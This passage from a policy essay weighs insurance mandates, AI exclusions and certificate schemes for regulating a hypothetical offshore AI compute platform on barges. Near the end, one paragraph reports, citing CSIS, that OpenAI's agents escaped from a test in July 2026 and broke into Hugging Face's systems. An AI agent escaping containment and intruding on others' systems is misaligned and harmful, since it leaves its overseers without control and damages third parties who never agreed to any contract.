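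Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, think such successes are less common than enthusiasts suggest. According to Trout, one of their objections is that an insurer may pay to find out what makes a customer safer, then lose the customer to a rival that charges less because it did no research. Insurers have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged customers to complete checklists rather than reduce risk. Even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be good at preventing losses.

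Cyber insurance is the sceptics' best evidence. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would spread good security practices. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this mostly failed. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers then set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Insurers did not anticipate the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020.

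Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit and says their worries helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts can be right, because insurers can require a simple control that nearly everyone agrees is useful but find it much harder to judge a complicated system. An insurer could easily count the chips on a platform, but even developers find it hard to assess the safety of the models trained on them.

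Trout examines when insurers do more good than harm. Insurance can make customers careless (moral hazard), and the insurer's inspections and pricing have to outweigh this effect. Trout expects insurers to manage this best when the risk is a rare catastrophe, the customers are few and large, and the insurer is specialised and preferably owned by its customers. A multibillion-dollar platform meets several of these conditions. Insurance insiders told him that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention, so an insurer would probably inspect the barges in person.

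A hull insurer would have little reason to inspect the computing, because it loses nothing if the chips train a forbidden model. Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument depends on insurers wanting to prevent the harm because they pay for it. Under the price cap on Russian oil, governments instead ordered insurers to police violations that cost them nothing, and the P&I clubs did the required paperwork and complained about it. A computing rule that relied on hull insurers would probably get a similar response.

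An insurer that covered harm from the models themselves would have its own reason to ask about those models, but only if victims could win in court. Trout warns that a liability insurer can reduce claims through legal manoeuvres without preventing any harm. Moving the computers beyond the reach of courts would be an extreme version of this. The platform would be just as dangerous, but the insurer would expect to pay less in claims and could charge a lower premium. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) make the more general point that insurance probably won't work without liability.

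### Proposals for compulsory AI insurance

The main proposals all assume a developer that courts or customers can reach. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, where whoever causes harm must pay for it even if they were careful. He says a disaster could be large enough to bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. Beyond that point the company has no financial reason to prevent further harm, so he wants courts to add punitive damages. He has also proposed compulsory insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

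Weil's approach would reach a platform whose owner has offices, customers or bank accounts in the country where the victims sue. It would do little against a company whose only assets are two barges in another country's harbour. A court might also refuse to hear the claim, as a Finnish court did after a tanker damaged cables outside Finland's territorial waters. Compulsory insurance would help if the law let victims claim directly from the insurer, as the Civil Liability Convention does, and if the insurer were somewhere they could sue it.

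Trout compares a weak mandate with a strong one. The weak mandate would make many companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, but it would exclude catastrophes and allow any insurer to provide the cover. He expects it to achieve very little. The strong mandate would apply only to the few leading developers and require at least $2 billion of cover for specific disasters, including attacks with chemical or biological weapons. It would bar "pure captives", which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company, and accept only insurers with a strong credit rating.

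The private market would not supply this coverage on its own. Trout thinks insurers might cover a few hundred million dollars at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, but expects supply to run out well before $2 billion. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers refused. His earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) bases the idea on nuclear power, where insurers pool their capacity and don't compete. A pool could pay for safety research because no rival would undercut it. A strong supporter of liability concedes in an Institute for Law & AI post that liability alone does not solve that problem. Trout works for an AI insurer that could benefit from a mandate, though he says it did not fund the research.

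CSIS sees a limit to applying the nuclear insurance model to AI. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, while companies use AI models in millions of places, and one fault could affect thousands of those places at once. Like a reactor, an offshore platform has a fixed location that inspectors could visit, but its models could harm people anywhere.

Trout's mandate would apply to an offshore operator that also develops or sells AI in the regulating country, but not to a foreign company with no business there. A mutual would have no reason to admit a company that refused inspections. The mandate might also encourage some developers to leave, as the price cap did with tanker owners.

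Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang propose a more market-based approach that combines a safety standard, independent audits and insurance priced according to the results. Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report, says insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely an AI system is to make errors before they cover it, which amounts to an audit. Such a scheme could influence a platform that sells computing to cautious Western companies, because those companies could ask for its certificate. An operator that trains models for its own use, or sells to customers who don't care, would not need one.

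### What the AI exclusions would change

Ordinary insurers are preparing to offer less AI coverage, even as researchers propose expanding it. Verisk, which writes standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. Many insurers have not used the option yet, and AIG says it has no current plans to.

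Cover for the largest developers is also small compared with what they might owe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in late 2025. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, will sell new AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

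These exclusions would have little effect on an offshore operator. They apply to policies that pay for harm to others, which an operator beyond the reach of the courts has little need for, and they appear in American forms that a foreign insurer doesn't use. They also don't affect cover for the chips themselves, which is what the operator's bank cares about. The Wall Street Journal report says insurers are racing to insure data centers, which the broker Aon calls "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity". An owner could therefore find plenty of insurers for its chips and still have no cover for the harm they might do to other people.

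The exclusions could still affect the platform's customers. A British or American company that can't insure its own use of AI might want its supplier to promise compensation, and an uninsured platform couldn't credibly do so. But large customers already accept weak promises. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. An offshore seller with low prices could probably find buyers on similar terms.

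### Three owners and one rule

The effect of the insurance rule depends heavily on who owns the platform. Suppose each owner wants two barges worth $4.6 billion in total, and full insurance costs 1% of their value, or $46 million, a year. The chance of losing everything is 1 in 200 each year, so an uninsured owner would lose an average of $23 million a year. These rates are assumptions, as are the interest rates below.

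The first owner is a company that borrows 60% of the cost, about $2.8 billion, at 8%. If it breaks the rules and loses its insurance, the bank withdraws. Shareholders might replace the loan, but they would want a 15% return, which would cost the company another $193 million a year. Or the company might find a foreign bank that lends at 10% and accepts a foreign insurer charging the same premium.

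| Owner without coalition insurance | Extra finance | Premium saved | Average uninsured loss | Net cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower with no other bank | $193m | $46m | $23m | $170m |
| Borrower with a foreign bank and insurer | $55m | – | – | $55m |
| Firm that pays cash | – | $46m | $23m | −$23m |
| State-backed operator, including the state's costs | – | $46m | $23m | −$23m |

An owner who could not borrow from another bank would need the forbidden computing to bring in an extra $170 million a year. This is a large penalty for a platform that has to earn about $750 million a year to recover its cost, and it would stop many ordinary businesses. Using a foreign bank and insurer would reduce the penalty by two thirds. The strength of the rule therefore depends on the coalition's control over the places where an owner could borrow and insure.

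A stricter rule could weaken the deterrent. If compliance also meant buying Trout's $2 billion of catastrophe cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, an owner who left would save another $120 million to $200 million a year. That saving would offset most or all of the borrower's penalty. A mutual might charge much less, but the coalition would still have to keep the cost of compliance below the cost of leaving.

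A company that pays cash saves money on average by going without insurance. Anthropic, for example, has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's reading of its stock market filing. Two barges would cost about 3.5% of that, so losing them would hurt the company but not ruin it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic plans such a platform. A company with that much cash might still want an insurance certificate to satisfy its customers, and it could get one from a captive, an insurer it owns, unless the rule barred captives.

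But a rich company usually has staff, customers and data centers on land, so a government can fine it, inspect its offices or threaten its other business without an insurer's help. A rich owner with nothing in any coalition country would be harder to reach. It would still need advanced chips, though, so a chip supplier would have far more influence over it than an insurer.

State-backed operators are the hardest to deter because their governments can pay for any losses and issue their own insurance certificates. Russia's state reinsurer gives tankers similar support. China already uses insurance to encourage AI. According to CSIS, four Chinese government agencies made AI a priority for specialised insurance in March 2026 and planned a system of risk reserves. These plans are for domestic technology, and no state has offered to insure a foreign platform that is avoiding another country's rules.

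A state with enough land and electricity would have little reason to put the computers at sea, where they cost more to maintain. If it did, it would probably choose its own waters, where no foreign government could inspect the computers. A small state is a more likely host for someone else's platform. It could guarantee the $67 million of treaty cover, but few small states could replace $4.6 billion of hardware. A bank would know this, so the state's guarantee would help a cash buyer much more than a borrower.

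### What a regulator would have to decide

The coalition would have to choose which insurers to recognise. Trout's conditions, a strong rating and no captives, would keep out most shell companies and stop rich owners from insuring themselves. They could also exclude a state insurer that is able to pay victims. If the coalition refused all such insurers, it might lose both its influence over the computing and any chance of compensation.

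Separate certificates for insurance and inspection would avoid some of this conflict. The insurance certificate would show that a solvent insurer covers fuel spills, wrecks and other harm from the structure. The coalition could accept it from any insurer with enough assets that a court could seize, including one in a country that rejects the coalition's AI rules. The inspection certificate would show that the platform's computers had passed inspection, and only approved inspectors could issue it. A state-backed operator might then buy proper wreck cover even if it refused the inspection.

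The certificate must also attest to something its signatory can check, unlike an insurer's attestation under the price cap. A surveyor could confirm the number and type of chips, the platform's power supply and its cables, and could check for tampering with monitoring equipment. Only people with access to the software could judge what the models are for. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and an insurer could rely on their reports. An operator that pays for the report and can choose among inspectors may look for a lenient one.

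Some AI policies already cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. This gives honest customers a reason to keep the insurer informed. But if an operator changes models without telling the insurer, the insurer can refuse the claim and the victim gets nothing. A rule like the Civil Liability Convention's, which makes the insurer pay victims a minimum amount anyway, would avoid this problem.

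Next the coalition would have to decide what to deny a platform that has no certificate. Port entry is a poor choice because the owner may never request it. Fuel, replacement chips, major repairs, cable connections and sales to companies in the coalition would work better because most owners need them repeatedly. Suppliers would check a three-month certificate at almost every fuel delivery, whereas a shipyard would check only once. An owner could avoid some of these checks by using satellites and suppliers outside the coalition, but this would probably cost more.

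The shipyard is still the best place to collect money, and the government there could require a deposit before a barge left, large enough to pay for removing the barge if its owner disappeared. The deposit would remain available if the insurer later cancelled the policy. The plan works only if the countries with large shipyards, including China, take part.

If the insurance lapses, a platform can stop computing without stopping anything that keeps it safe, which is an advantage over a loaded tanker. Customers and cable operators could disconnect it while the crew kept the pumps, lights and fire systems running. The insurer should stay liable for spills and wrecks for at least three months, as insurers do under the Civil Liability Convention. Governments would also need to let tugs, salvage crews and enough fuel for emergencies reach the platform.

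An operator might keep computing without insurance, and the danger would remain. If the barge broke loose and leaked diesel, the nearest country would pay for most of the damage. That country would have been better off if a Western insurer had covered the platform without asking about the chips. The coalition should therefore tie its AI rules to the insurance that protects the owner's hardware, not to the insurance that covers harm to other people. The price cap did the opposite when it made P&I insurance depend on the price of oil.

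People harmed by the models would have even less protection than people on the coast. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and asked it for $100 million in computing. OpenAI had not agreed to provide this when CSIS described the case. A victim would have much more trouble getting compensation from an anonymous company at sea than from a well-known company in its own country.

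A victim's own insurance may help. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, says a typical cyber policy can cover an attack by software as well as one by a person, while the AI operator's policy may not. But many small businesses have no cyber insurance, and someone who loses savings to an automated fraud may have no policy to claim on.

Governments could also create a fund for AI harm, like the IOPC Funds for oil spills, and finance it with a charge on advanced chips, which even an offshore owner usually has to buy. Trout objects to funds that charge everyone the same, because a careless company pays no more than a careful one. That is a good objection on land, where insurance might make companies more careful, but it matters less for an operator who has already put the computers beyond the reach of insurers and courts.
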